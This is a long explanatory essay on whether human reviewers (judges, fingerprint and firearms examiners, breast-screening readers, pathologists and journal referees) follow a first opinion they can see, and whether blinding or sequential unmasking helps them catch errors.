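A judge should grant a search warrant only if the officer's sworn statement shows probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) analysed 33,465 applications that nearly 120 Utah judges reviewed between March 2017 and January 2020. The judges approved over 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. Utah's system records when a judge opens each application and when the judge decides, and the median time between the two was three minutes and three seconds. One in ten reviews took a minute or less.

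The approval rate is weak evidence of how well judges review. Judges would approve 93% of applications if 7% were flawed and they caught them all, or if 14% were flawed and they caught half. The researchers could not get the text of refused applications, so nobody can calculate hit and false-alarm rates. They read a random sample of 231 approved applications, expecting most to be justified, and found several with very thin support. In one, police had found a stolen gun in a car and wanted DNA from two people who had been in the car, but didn't explain in the affidavit what the DNA would show.

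The review times are more revealing. An average adult reads nonfiction at about 238 words a minute. Dividing the median length of an affidavit by the median review time gives a rough idea of how fast judges would have had to read:

| Approved applications | Median review time | Speed needed for the whole affidavit | Speed needed for the facts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 min 50 s | 346 words a minute | 164 words a minute |
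| Approved within a minute | 43 s | 1,407 words a minute | 611 words a minute |

The second row leaves out drink-driving warrants and resubmitted applications. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed at least half of all approved affidavits or did not read them in full. That is probably right, but about half of a typical affidavit is standard wording and an account of the officer's career. In the median case, a judge who skipped to the facts had time to read them at an ordinary pace. Judges who approved within a minute usually did not have time even for that. One of them took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time search based on an affidavit with nearly 2,700 words of dense facts.

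The researchers also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect match). The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some applications stayed open for hours and a few extreme values can distort a correlation. After the researchers adjusted for the judge's background, the type of warrant and similar factors, ten extra words went with about one extra second, a rate of 600 words a minute, which is still a skimming pace.

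When The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported on earlier data, court officials offered innocent explanations for quick approvals. They said a judge who had already refused an application might need only a moment to check the correction, and an officer might file several applications with the same facts. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested both explanations. Counting only first submissions raised the median approval time by three seconds, and removing near-identical affidavits lowered it. Leaving out drink-driving warrants, which are simple and urgent, raised the median by 21 seconds. The software doesn't explain the short times either, since a 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings found a median of two minutes and 12 seconds. The Utah judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the new study contained some inaccuracies.

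Refusals took a median of nearly seven minutes, longer than approvals, even though a judge can refuse as soon as one requirement is missing but has to check all of them before approving. This suggests that judges expect to approve and slow down when something looks wrong, although some of the extra time must go on writing the reason for a refusal.

Most approvals were probably due to sound applications, since officers learn what judges want. But that can't easily explain why, within a single district, some judges approved nearly every application while others approved fewer than 80%. Officers told the researchers that they sometimes waited for a more favourable judge to come on shift, which would affect the mix of applications each judge saw. However, officers would have no reason to wait if all judges applied the same threshold.

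Anchoring is the hardest part to measure, because every judge saw what the officer wanted. A court couldn't hide the request, since a judge has to know what the police propose to search, but it could stop pre-filling the judge's answer. One judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant to seize "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The warrant didn't name the owner, so on its face it covered anybody's phone of that description. The officer had entered the phone in the field for the place to be searched, and the judge had apparently let the software copy the mistake. A name did appear in the four sentences of facts at the end of the affidavit. If the judge had needed to enter the owner's name on the form, the judge would have had to read that far to find it.

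### Findings copied from the prosecutor

Texas courts are a more extreme case. In a procedure called state habeas corpus, a prisoner sentenced to death can ask the trial court to consider evidence missed at trial, such as signs of intellectual disability or proof that the defence lawyer failed to investigate. Each side proposes findings of fact and conclusions of law, and the judge must then issue written findings and recommend whether to grant relief.

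In *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, Steiker, Marcus and Posel examined 191 contested sets of findings from Harris County, which includes Houston. In 183 of them, or 96%, the judge adopted everything the prosecutors had proposed, word for word. In 167, the judge didn't even change the heading, so the court's ruling still had the title of the prosecution's proposal. Judges wrote something of their own in only two of the 185 cases in which they recommended against the prisoner.

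The study also reports that judges adopted verbatim 20,261 of the 21,275 individual findings that prosecutors proposed. The 183 sets are the better measure, because a judge who signs the last page of a document adopts a hundred findings with one decision.

Judges could copy at a high rate and still decide each case on the evidence. Most of these claims may have been weak, and American judges often let the winning side draft the order. A judge could study the evidence, decide for the state and then sign the state's draft to save time, in which case the copying would show only who wrote the order.

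The dates make this hard to believe in some cases. One judge adopted 169 findings on the day prosecutors filed them, although the record included a four-day hearing. Another signed the prosecution's proposals 13 days before the deadline, when the defence had not yet submitted its own. A third signed 106 findings in error before the defence had filed, then signed the same findings again three weeks after it did. On one set, a judge wrote, "I think I've previously signed this." The files also contain sticky notes that suggest prosecutors sometimes handed drafts to judges privately.

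Not every judge signed without reading. One crossed out two phrases about the search of a prisoner's cell, so that judge must have read at least as far as finding 76. In another case, the court adopted the prosecution's findings on 47 claims but recommended relief on the remaining one, intellectual disability. Judges who adopt nearly everything may still be checking for the point that matters. But Steiker and colleagues could confirm live hearings in only 25 cases. When there was no live hearing, the judge often had to choose between conflicting sworn statements without hearing anyone questioned.

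The copying looks like judges skipping the work or deferring to the prosecution, rather than anchoring on its draft. An anchored judge would still write their own findings, though ones that leaned towards the draft. Hiding the draft until the judge had written something would stop the copying, but mainly by forcing the judge to do the work.

The three scholars are not neutral. Marcus later represented Anthony Medina, a prisoner whose case the study discusses, in a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asked the US Supreme Court to hear an appeal. This is a reason to be careful with their account of particular cases, but anyone can check the counts against the court files.

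### Why appeal courts usually agree

The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals makes the final decision in these cases. According to an earlier study that Steiker and colleagues cite, it adopted the trial court's findings and conclusions in 92% of the cases examined across the state. This agreement is not necessarily another sign that reviewers follow whatever conclusion they see.

An appeal court, however, has a narrower job than a second radiologist or an audit manager. It usually decides questions of law for itself, but it accepts a finding of fact that the trial judge could reasonably have reached, even if it would have reached a different one. The usual justification is that the trial judge saw the witnesses, while the appeal court has only a transcript. Deference also saves courts from trying every case twice.

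Suppose trial judges get a disputed fact wrong in 20% of appeals, but only a quarter of those mistakes are clear enough for the rules to allow a reversal. A careful, unbiased appeal court will still uphold 95% of the findings, including three-quarters of the mistaken ones. Detecting bias would require knowing which findings the rules allowed the court to overturn.

The Texas court gives "almost total deference" to findings of historical fact, even when the trial judge relied on written statements, so it can't justify deferring on the ground that the judge saw the witnesses. It also seems to defer mainly to findings for the state. The Harris County judges recommended relief only six times, and Steiker and colleagues cite several cases in which the higher court rejected such a recommendation. A rule of deference would protect findings for the prisoner too. This asymmetry is better evidence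 of a leaning than the 92%, though the court may have disagreed on the law, where it owes no deference, and a handful of cases can't settle the matter.

Deference also makes copied findings more dangerous. As the Death Penalty Information Center explains, a prosecutor's findings become the court's own once the judge signs them, and later courts, including federal courts, must defer to them. A case may pass through three courts while only the prosecutor has examined the facts closely. A wrong finding behind a correct result, the legal equivalent of a right-answer error, still matters because a later court may rely on it to reject a different claim.

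### Anchoring on a number

Unlike court records, experiments can isolate the effect of a suggested answer. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues combined 29 studies in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, with 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 were legal professionals or law students. The participants read or watched a case and set a prison term or a sum of money. Some saw a number before deciding, such as a prosecutor's demand or the damages a plaintiff claimed.

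The average difference between groups was 0.58 standard deviations in designs that compared an anchor with no anchor, and 0.91 in designs that compared a high anchor with a low one. Legal professionals shifted slightly less than laypeople in both designs, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

These averages are probably too high, because journals tend to publish striking results. Bystranowski and colleagues checked for this with a method called trim-and-fill. The results of small studies vary widely by chance, but they should scatter evenly around the true average. If many small studies report large effects and few report small ones, some studies that found small effects have probably gone unpublished. Trim-and-fill estimates how many results are missing, adds them as mirror images of the large ones and recalculates the average. It added 14 results to each design, and the averages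 fell to 0.40 and 0.62.

An effect of 0.40 would put the typical person who saw an anchor at about the 66th percentile of those who saw none, which is still a substantial shift in a prison sentence. But the correction is uncertain because the method works poorly when the true effect varies between studies, as it clearly did here.

In one experiment that the meta-analysis describes, a higher claim for damages raised the award without changing how severe people thought the harm was, even though a claim may indicate how badly the plaintiff suffered. In another, participants moved towards a prosecutor's demand even though they knew it was random. Across the meta-analysis, irrelevant numbers had nearly as much effect as relevant ones. This is less reassuring than *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which found that random anchors had little or no effect. But the irrelevant numbers in the legal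 studies included a journalist's suggestion and an award on a television court show, which people may reasonably find more informative than a spin of a wheel.

Changing the order of sentencing recommendations may not reduce their influence. In *Combined anchoring* (2021), a preregistered experiment on 475 German law students, the prosecution's and the defence's recommendations both influenced the sentence, but their order made no difference. The results best fitted the idea that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence. A second recommendation may therefore balance the average sentence without making any individual judge rely less on what each side recommends.

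Like most research on anchoring, these experiments test how people choose numbers, not how they decide whether to approve or refuse something. They also measure how far people's answers moved rather than whether people made more mistakes, because a case rarely has one correct sentence. They give good reason to expect that courts lean toward the conclusion put before them, but they can't explain why a judge approved a warrant in 39 seconds.

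### The Mayfield fingerprint

Forensic examination offers a better test, because two fingerprints either came from the same finger or did not. The best-known misidentification followed the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A computer search produced a list of possible matches, which included Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's, a second examiner verified the match, and a supervisor agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield, and a court-appointed expert also confirmed the identification.

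All four were wrong. The Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification after examining his fingerprints. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI formally apologised.

The inspector general explained the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The two men's prints were unusually similar, but examiners had overlooked what the inspector general called "important differences" (Los Angeles Times, *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI’s Sloppy Work*, 2006). They had also reasoned in a circle. After looking at Mayfield's clear print, they began to see features in the unclear print from the bag that they had not marked before, and they then counted those features as evidence that the prints matched. They explained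 away differences between the prints.

This is a clear case of leaning on the conclusion. The examiners looked closely, but knowing the answer changed what they saw. The verifier also knew that a respected colleague had already made the identification, so the second opinion was not independent.

However, hiding the first examiner's conclusion might not have prevented the error. A computer search picks out the most similar prints from an enormous collection. If one unrelated print in ten million is similar enough to fool an expert, a search of 50 million will turn up about five such prints. A verifier unaware of the first opinion would still have compared the same two deceptively similar prints, and might well have made the same mistake. Two independent reviewers offer much less protection when the evidence itself misleads them.

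In April, weeks before the arrest, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison of the print with Mayfield's was negative. The FBI stood by its identification instead of starting the comparison afresh. Independent review is useful only if somebody is prepared to find out who is right when reviewers disagree.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General recommended, among other changes, that examiners document the features of a crime-scene print before comparing it with anybody's fingerprints. This was to help prevent circular reasoning, in which a suspect's print influences the features an examiner finds in the crime-scene print. It also recommended new procedures for blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion and so can't be influenced by it.

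### Do verifiers follow the first examiner?

Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim tested fingerprint verification in 2009 by asking experts to compare pairs of prints. One group had no other information, another saw a report with suggested conclusions, and a third saw the report and believed that its conclusions came from an internationally known examiner. The suggested conclusions influenced the experts who saw them, who gave fewer definite answers and fewer wrong answers than those who had no other information. Laypeople who did a similar exercise were more easily led than the experts, especially when the suggestion was wrong.

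The result counts against the idea that a verifier simply copies a famous colleague. But the experts may only have raised their threshold for a definite answer, without getting better at telling matching prints from non-matching ones. Experts in an experiment may also be more alert to a trap than on an ordinary working day, when contradicting a colleague delays the case.

In 2020, Mattijssen and colleagues studied real casework by firearms examiners, who compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. A second examiner checks the result. Second examiners who didn't know the first conclusion disagreed with it far more often than those who did. This is the clearest sign in this field that reviewers follow a conclusion they can see, though harder cases in the blind checks could also explain the difference.

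More disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that blind reviewers caught more errors. In casework, nobody knows for certain which gun fired the bullet. Firearms examiners may also use a scale to report how strongly the marks support a common source, so two competent examiners can differ by one step without either having made a serious mistake.

Suppose a first examiner and a blind verifier each answer yes or no, are right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases they disagree 180 times. The first examiner is wrong in 90 of those cases and the verifier is wrong in the other 90. Both are wrong in only ten cases. Blind verification therefore exposes 90 of the first examiner's 100 errors, but the first examiner is right in half of the disagreements, so the laboratory needs another way to settle each one.

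### Sequential unmasking

Sequential unmasking controls what an examiner sees and when. Krane and colleagues proposed it for DNA analysis in 2008. In 2015, Dror and colleagues developed it into linear sequential unmasking, which applies to any work that compares evidence from a crime with a sample from a known person. For a fingerprint, it works roughly as follows.

1. A case manager removes information that the examiner doesn't need, such as a confession or the suspect's criminal record.
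2. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone, marks its features, and records how clear each one is and how confident they are about it.
3. The laboratory saves this record before the examiner sees the suspect's fingerprints.
4. The examiner compares the two prints and reaches a conclusion.
5. The examiner may revise the original markings, but has to keep both versions and explain the change. A stricter version allows changes only to features that the examiner had marked as doubtful.

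A laboratory can then add blind verification by having a second examiner repeat steps 2 to 5 without seeing the first examiner's markings or conclusion.

Like commit-then-reveal, the method delays information but doesn't withhold it permanently. In the Mayfield case, it would have left a record of what the examiners saw in the unclear print before they looked at Mayfield's, so any feature they added afterwards would have stood out. The two prints really were similar, so the examiners might still have made the wrong identification, though with fewer points in its favour.

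Some forensic scientists object to working blind. In a 2010 letter, John Thornton rejected it as a cure for bias, arguing that scientists need to understand a case to examine it properly. An examiner who doesn't know how a surface was handled may choose the wrong test or misread a smudge. Supporters reply that a case manager can pass on relevant information, but whoever decides what is relevant may get it wrong.

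A clear print can also legitimately help an examiner understand an unclear one. Knowing where to look may help the examiner spot a real ridge, just as it may help a radiologist spot a real shadow. A rule against all later changes would lose those discoveries. Keeping the versions from before and after a change is a sensible compromise, because it lets another expert judge whether the new feature is really there.

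The practical objections to blind verification are about staff and time. A small laboratory may have only two fingerprint examiners, who sit in the same room and know each other's cases. Verifying every comparison blind would also double much of the work. After the Mayfield error, the FBI adopted blind verification for selected cases, chiefly those that rest on a single print, where a mistake is least likely to come to light otherwise. The forensic science department in Costa Rica has tried an expanded version of sequential unmasking for questioned documents, but many laboratories still let the verifier see the first examiner's conclusion.

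The method suits fingerprints because a laboratory can give a second examiner the crime-scene print on its own, as with an X-ray. A judge reading an affidavit would still see the officer's version of events even if the request were masked.

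## Does hiding the first opinion help doctors find errors?

Researchers can study blind checking on a larger scale in breast screening than in any forensic laboratory, and within a few years they can usually tell which women had cancer.

Women in England's breast screening programme have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two trained readers each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. About four in five recalled women turn out not to have cancer. Some women who are not recalled learn that they have cancer before their next mammogram. These "interval cancers" include tumours that the readers missed and tumours that have grown since.

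A second reader finds cancers that the first one misses, but also recalls additional women who don't have cancer. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screenings in which the second reader could not see the first decision. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. Most of those cancers were small or at a very early stage, and some might never have caused harm.

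Radiologists have long worried that a second reader who knows the first opinion will repeat its mistakes. In a 1967 monograph, Smith called this "alliterative error". A radiologist who reads a colleague's report before looking at the image may miss the same abnormality or give too much weight to the same harmless shadow. Hiding the first opinion is called blinding, though some Dutch papers use "independent" for reading that is not blinded.

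Hiding the first opinion from the second reader was awkward when mammograms were on film. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) describes Dutch second readers who could see the first opinion but "aimed not to see it" before deciding. Software makes hiding it easy, and in the English system the first reader can choose a setting that shows the second reader the word "Entered" instead of the decision. The second reader can switch the setting off or look in the paper notes, but each reads at least 5,000 mammograms a year and rarely has time for the notes.

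### What blinding changed in England

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres to compare second readers who were blinded to the first reader's opinion with those who were not. The second reader was blinded for 34% of the women. Among women attending their first screening whom the first reader had recalled, blinded second readers also recalled 69.8%, and unblinded ones recalled 74.7%. Among those the first reader had not recalled, blinded second readers recalled 2.33% and unblinded ones 2.32%.

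When the readers disagreed, a third reader or a small panel made the decision, a step called arbitration. The results after arbitration were as follows:

| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Share of all cancers caught, counting interval cancers within three years | 82.4% | 82.6% |

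Blinding was associated with about two fewer needless recalls per 1,000 women and no clear change in the number of cancers found. After adjusting for age, first or later screening, reader and centre, Cooper and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding a cancer were 1.029 times as high with blinding (95% interval 0.970 to 1.089).

That interval includes differences large enough to matter. England invited 2.5 million women for screening in 2023–24 and 70% attended, according to *Theme 4*, a project page from EEPRU, a British health-economics research unit. At the unblinded group's detection rate, screening those who attended would find about 15,000 cancers. The interval would then run from roughly 450 fewer cancers detected a year with blinding to 1,300 more.

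In England, seeing the first reader's opinion seems to have influenced second readers only when that opinion was "recall". Alliterative error ought to work in both directions, so a visible "no recall" should have influenced them just as much. One possible reason it didn't is that first readers pass about 95% of women, so second readers already expect a "no recall" and learn more from seeing a "recall".

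This asymmetry matters because the second reader is there mainly to find cancers that the first reader missed, all of which are among the women the first reader did not recall. Blinding did not make second readers recall more of these women, but it made them less likely to agree with the first reader's decision to recall someone. It therefore exposed more of the first reader's errors, but these were needless recalls rather than missed cancers. Even so, the programme as a whole became barely better at telling women with cancer from women without it. The d′ calculated from Cooper and colleagues' figures is 2.80 with blinding and 2.77 without.

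### Was it the blinding?

The centres were not randomly assigned to blinding. Fourteen blinded nearly all their second readers, 23 blinded almost none, and only six had a substantial mix, so comparing blinded with unblinded reading mostly compares one group of centres with another.

Cooper and colleagues found a sign that the groups differed in other ways. First readers recalled 5.09% of women when the second reader was blinded and 5.35% when the second reader was not, although first readers decide before there is another opinion to see. The blinded centres may have had more experienced readers or served different women. First readers in the unblinded centres may also have recalled women more readily because they knew a colleague would see their decision.

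The six mixed centres provide a partial check, since each used both blinded and unblinded reading. Among the 179,573 women screened there, the odds of recall were still about 12% lower with blinding. But readers at these centres chose whether to read blind, and those who preferred to may have been more careful in general.

The drop in agreement is harder to explain by differences between centres. First readers who recall fewer women are presumably recalling the more obvious cases, so second readers should agree with them more often. If second readers at blinded centres had been stricter about recalls in general, they would also have recalled fewer of the women whom the first reader had passed, but they did not.

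The drop is also about large enough to explain the difference in recalls. Across all the women, second readers rejected 38.6% of the first reader's recalls when blinded and 33.0% when not. First readers recall about 53 women per 1,000, so blinding sends roughly three more of those recalls to arbitration. If every recall that both readers wanted went ahead, arbitrators must have turned down about three-quarters of the disputed ones. Blinding would then spare a little over two women per 1,000 a recall, close to the observed difference of two. The true effect is probably smaller, because the first readers' lower recall rate must account for some of that difference.

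### How the rule for settling disagreements matters

A Dutch experiment found a much larger benefit. A screening region in the south of the Netherlands alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded reading from 2009 to 2011. The programme caught 83% of cancers with blinded reading and 76% with unblinded reading, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues report in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*.

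Blinding also put more healthy women through tests. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, counted biopsies in women who turned out not to have cancer. Blinding raised ultrasound-guided needle biopsies from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screenings, and X-ray-guided biopsies from 4.7 to 5.9. The monthly alternation makes this comparison fairer than England's, because the region and its screening programme stayed the same. However, the experiment covered only about 85,000 screenings, which found some 600 cancers.

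The Dutch region had no arbitration and recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall, so a second opinion could only add recalls.

If the first reader judges a woman's mammogram normal and the second sees a faint shadow, the Dutch region recalls her. An English centre asks an arbitrator, who may decide that the shadow is harmless, so the programme can miss a cancer that the second reader found. Public Health England's *NHS Breast Screening Programme Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) acknowledges that an arbitrator can reduce needless recalls but can't increase the number of cancers caught.

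Now suppose the first reader sees a shadow that the second would have called harmless. The Dutch region recalls the woman whatever the second reader thinks, so it doesn't matter if the second reader defers to the first. It does matter at an English centre, where an arbitrator can spare her the tests if the second reader objects.

Blinding can catch more cancers with or without arbitration, but it can prevent needless recalls only with arbitration. Arbitration will also miss some of the extra cancers that blinding catches. The Dutch researchers estimated the effect of the rule by having a third reader go back over the disagreements. The last row of the table comes from a companion study that Cooper and colleagues summarise.

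| How the programme settles disagreements | Cancers caught, blinded | Cancers caught, not blinded | Women recalled, blinded | Women recalled, not blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall every woman in dispute | 83.2% | 76.0% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Arbitrate only the least suspicious cases | 81.2% | 74.6% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Arbitrate every dispute | 76.0% | 72.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% |

With full arbitration, the advantage of blinding shrinks from about seven percentage points to about three, and blinding leads to slightly fewer recalls, as it did in England. The three-point difference could be due to chance. The third reader judged the cases retrospectively, with no patient waiting for the decision, and might have been more cautious in real screening.

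A programme could also have the two readers discuss their disagreements. In Duijm and colleagues' study, the readers were not blinded, and after discussing a disagreement they referred the woman if at least one of them still wanted to. At least one reader had flagged 1,473 of the 106,093 mammograms. After discussion, the readers referred all but 25 of those women, and one of the 25 had cancer.

The rule doesn't explain everything. Under the Dutch system, blinding can catch more cancers only among women the first reader decided not to recall, so Dutch second readers were probably less willing to recall a woman when they saw that a colleague had not. English second readers apparently didn't have this reluctance. Perhaps the rule affects how willing people are to disagree. A Dutch reader who overruled a colleague was sending a woman to hospital on their own authority, while an English reader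 was only asking for a third opinion. This is a guess, but if it is right, a firm that wants its reviewers to contradict the author should make objections lead to another review rather than an immediate rejection.

### Junior readers and senior colleagues

de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, looked at a Scottish service in which second readers started out blinded but could choose to see the first opinion. They analysed 83,265 sets of mammograms read by 11 people, who formed 81 pairs when the order of reading is taken into account. Agreement was higher when the first reader was the more experienced of the two and lower when the second reader was.

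Experience alone can't easily explain this, since the same two people should agree equally often whoever reads first. Yet for four of the ten readers de Vries and colleagues could compare, agreement with their partners differed significantly depending on whether they read first or second. The most likely explanation is that junior readers looked at the senior reader's decision and followed it, but the researchers could not confirm this because the system did not record who had looked.

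The study found no link between a pair's level of agreement and the number of cancers it detected, and concluded that the deference had no visible adverse effect on the service. This is weak evidence that the deference was harmless, because the screenings found only 712 cancers, about nine per pair, which is far too few to show a modest effect. The study also did not count interval cancers.

De Vries and colleagues suggest letting newly qualified readers see the first opinion so that they can learn from it. But these readers could learn just as much by recording their own decision before seeing the senior reader's.

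### Second opinions on skin biopsies

Pathologists face a similar choice when they give a second opinion on a biopsy. Much of the research concerns melanocytic lesions, growths of pigment cells that range from ordinary moles to invasive melanoma. These lesions are notoriously hard to classify.

In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) had 187 pathologists each sort 48 biopsies into five classes of severity without seeing anyone else's answers. They counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the consensus of three leading specialists. They then used a computer to form every possible group of three pathologists who had judged the same biopsy, and took each group's majority diagnosis, or the middle one if all three differed.

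A single pathologist was wrong 47.9% of the time and a group of three 44.8%. The groups halved the share of diagnoses that were too severe, from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the share that were too mild barely changed (41.6% and 41.7%). A majority vote corrects a mistake only when most of the group doesn't make it. With moderately abnormal moles, for example, a single pathologist gave too mild a diagnosis 62.8% of the time, and a group of three did so 65.8% of the time. The earlier arithmetic in favour of independent reviewers depends on them missing different errors, but these pathologists often missed the same ones.

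Since all the pathologists worked blind, these figures measure the value of independent second opinions, but not whether pathologists do better or worse when they know the first diagnosis.

### Showing pathologists an earlier diagnosis

Elmore and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, tested the effect of knowing a prior diagnosis in a randomised trial. They asked 149 dermatopathologists, who specialise in skin biopsies, to diagnose 18 cases each. At least a year later, the participants diagnosed the same slides again without being told they had seen them before. For a random selection of cases, they also saw a real diagnosis from another specialist, which the researchers always chose to be more or less severe than the participant's own first answer.

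People change their minds about difficult slides even without seeing another diagnosis, so the trial used cases with no earlier diagnosis shown as the baseline. Participants who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely as at baseline to give a more severe answer than they had the first time, and those who saw a milder one were 1.38 times as likely to give a milder answer.

Participants were poor judges of how much first opinions influenced them. Nearly a third had said at the outset that they were not influenced at all, according to The Medical Republic's *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?*. MDedge reports that a more severe first diagnosis still made this group 1.29 times as likely to raise the severity of their own, compared with 1.64 times for those who said they were "somewhat influenced", a difference that could be due to chance.

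Participants also abandoned correct answers. According to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, seeing a more severe diagnosis made participants 1.96 times as likely to give a more severe one the second time if their first answer had been right, and 1.46 times as likely if it had been wrong.

This is the best evidence in medicine that seeing a conclusion sways experts, because the study randomly assigned who saw one. It is weaker evidence that seeing the conclusion makes them less accurate overall. The diagnosis shown always differed from the one the participant had made, so it was wrong whenever the participant had been right. In ordinary practice, a doctor who would have been right will often see a correct first opinion, which does no harm. Elmore told The Medical Republic that knowing the first diagnosis "lowers the accuracy", a broader claim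 than this design supports.

Courtesy, as well as anchoring, may partly explain the first diagnosis's influence. Clinicians told Elmore that they were inclined to support a colleague's diagnosis to avoid upsetting them. Blinding removes that pressure during the examination, though it returns if the second doctor later learns that they disagree. Doctors also have more reason to rely on someone else's opinion when slides are difficult. Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that this is why the effects were so large, and adds that second opinions matter most in difficult cases.

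### As accurate, but more often unanimous

In *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022) address accuracy more directly. They compared panels of three specialists on 100 biopsies. On the blinded panels, all three worked separately. On the others, the second specialist saw the first diagnosis and the third saw both earlier ones. This time the researchers did not choose earlier diagnoses to contradict the reviewer. The majority or middle diagnosis again counted as the panel's answer.

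Single specialists were right 65.3% of the time, blinded panels 69.2% and unblinded panels 69.9%. A second opinion helped a little, and blinding made no clear difference. The two kinds of panel came from separate studies, but their specialists had similar backgrounds.

If specialists made their mistakes independently, a panel of three should have been right at least 72% of the time. The blinded panels fell short of that, so even specialists who can't see one another's answers tend to misread the same slides. Unblinded reviewers were less independent but had extra information that was right about two-thirds of the time, and the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

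Blinding did reduce how often all three specialists agreed, from 59.8% of readings to 49.9%. When the panel's answer was wrong, all three still agreed in 29.9% of unblinded readings and 19.0% of blinded ones. Third reviewers were also more confident when they agreed with both earlier opinions. For one melanoma of the most serious class, seven of the 16 unblinded panels gave a diagnosis at least two classes too mild, and two of those seven were unanimous.

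A laboratory could treat disagreement as a warning and send the case for further tests. Kerr and colleagues' figures imply roughly these rates:

| | Blinded panels | Unblinded panels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on which the panel disagreed (hits) | 81% | 70% |
| Right answers on which the panel disagreed (false alarms) | 36% | 27% |

Blinded panels would flag more mistakes but also question more correct diagnoses. Most of the gain comes from a lower threshold for doubting a diagnosis, since d′, which measures how well reviewers tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones, is only slightly higher (1.23 against 1.13). The extra warnings are still worth having for a disease as dangerous as melanoma, but a laboratory that simply takes the majority answer ignores them.

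Kerr and colleagues propose that the second doctor should make a diagnosis blind and then discuss any disagreement with the first. This is close to commit-then-reveal, and some pathologists already do something like it. Nima Mesbah Ardakani, a dermatopathologist in Perth, told The Medical Republic that he and his colleagues look at the first opinion only after forming their own, but still want to know what it was. Most of Kerr and colleagues' participants said that they read the first opinion after viewing the slides but before finalising their diagnosis. But unless the second doctor writes down a diagnosis before reading the first opinion, nobody can tell afterwards whether that opinion changed it, and Elmore's participants show that people's own impressions of whether they were influenced are unreliable.

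### Looking again is not checking an argument

All these second readers and pathologists examined an image, and none had to follow a colleague's reasoning. In Kerr and colleagues' study, the on-screen message gave the earlier diagnosis and attributed it to an experienced specialist, but did not include the specialist's reasons.

Doctors who weren't shown the first opinion still saw the whole image, whereas masking the conclusion of a written argument removes part of what is under review. The medical studies also scored only whether the verdict was right. A doctor who recalls a woman for more tests because of a harmless shadow is scored as correct if she has a tumour elsewhere, so these results can't show whether blinding helps anyone notice bad reasons for a right answer.

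## Does hiding the results help peer reviewers find errors?

Unlike a second radiologist, the reviewers of a scientific paper have an argument to check, made up of a question, a method, results and the author's interpretation of them. Several research teams have sent journal reviewers papers containing known mistakes and counted how many the reviewers mentioned. Those counts show whether reviewers notice faulty work, which a tally of right and wrong verdicts can't show.

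### The same method with opposite results

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) invited 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal to judge a short paper, and 67 did. The paper described an invented experiment on whether children lose interest in puzzles after being rewarded for solving them. Critics of behaviourism said they do, and behaviourists mostly denied it. Every copy had the same introduction and method. One group of reviewers saw results that supported the behaviourist view, and a second saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that the results contradicted it. A third group saw no results. The last two groups saw ambiguous results, which the discussion interpreted as supporting the behaviourist view in one group's copies and as contradicting it in the other's.

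The method section also contained a mistake that Mahoney had not intended. It said that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Mahoney counted how many reviewers pointed this out, and also had them rate the method and recommend a decision, both scored here from 0 to 6:

| What the reviewer saw | Rating of the method | Recommendation | Pointed out the mistake |
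|---|---|---|---|
| Results for rewards | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results against rewards | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous results, discussed as for rewards | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous results, discussed as against rewards | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

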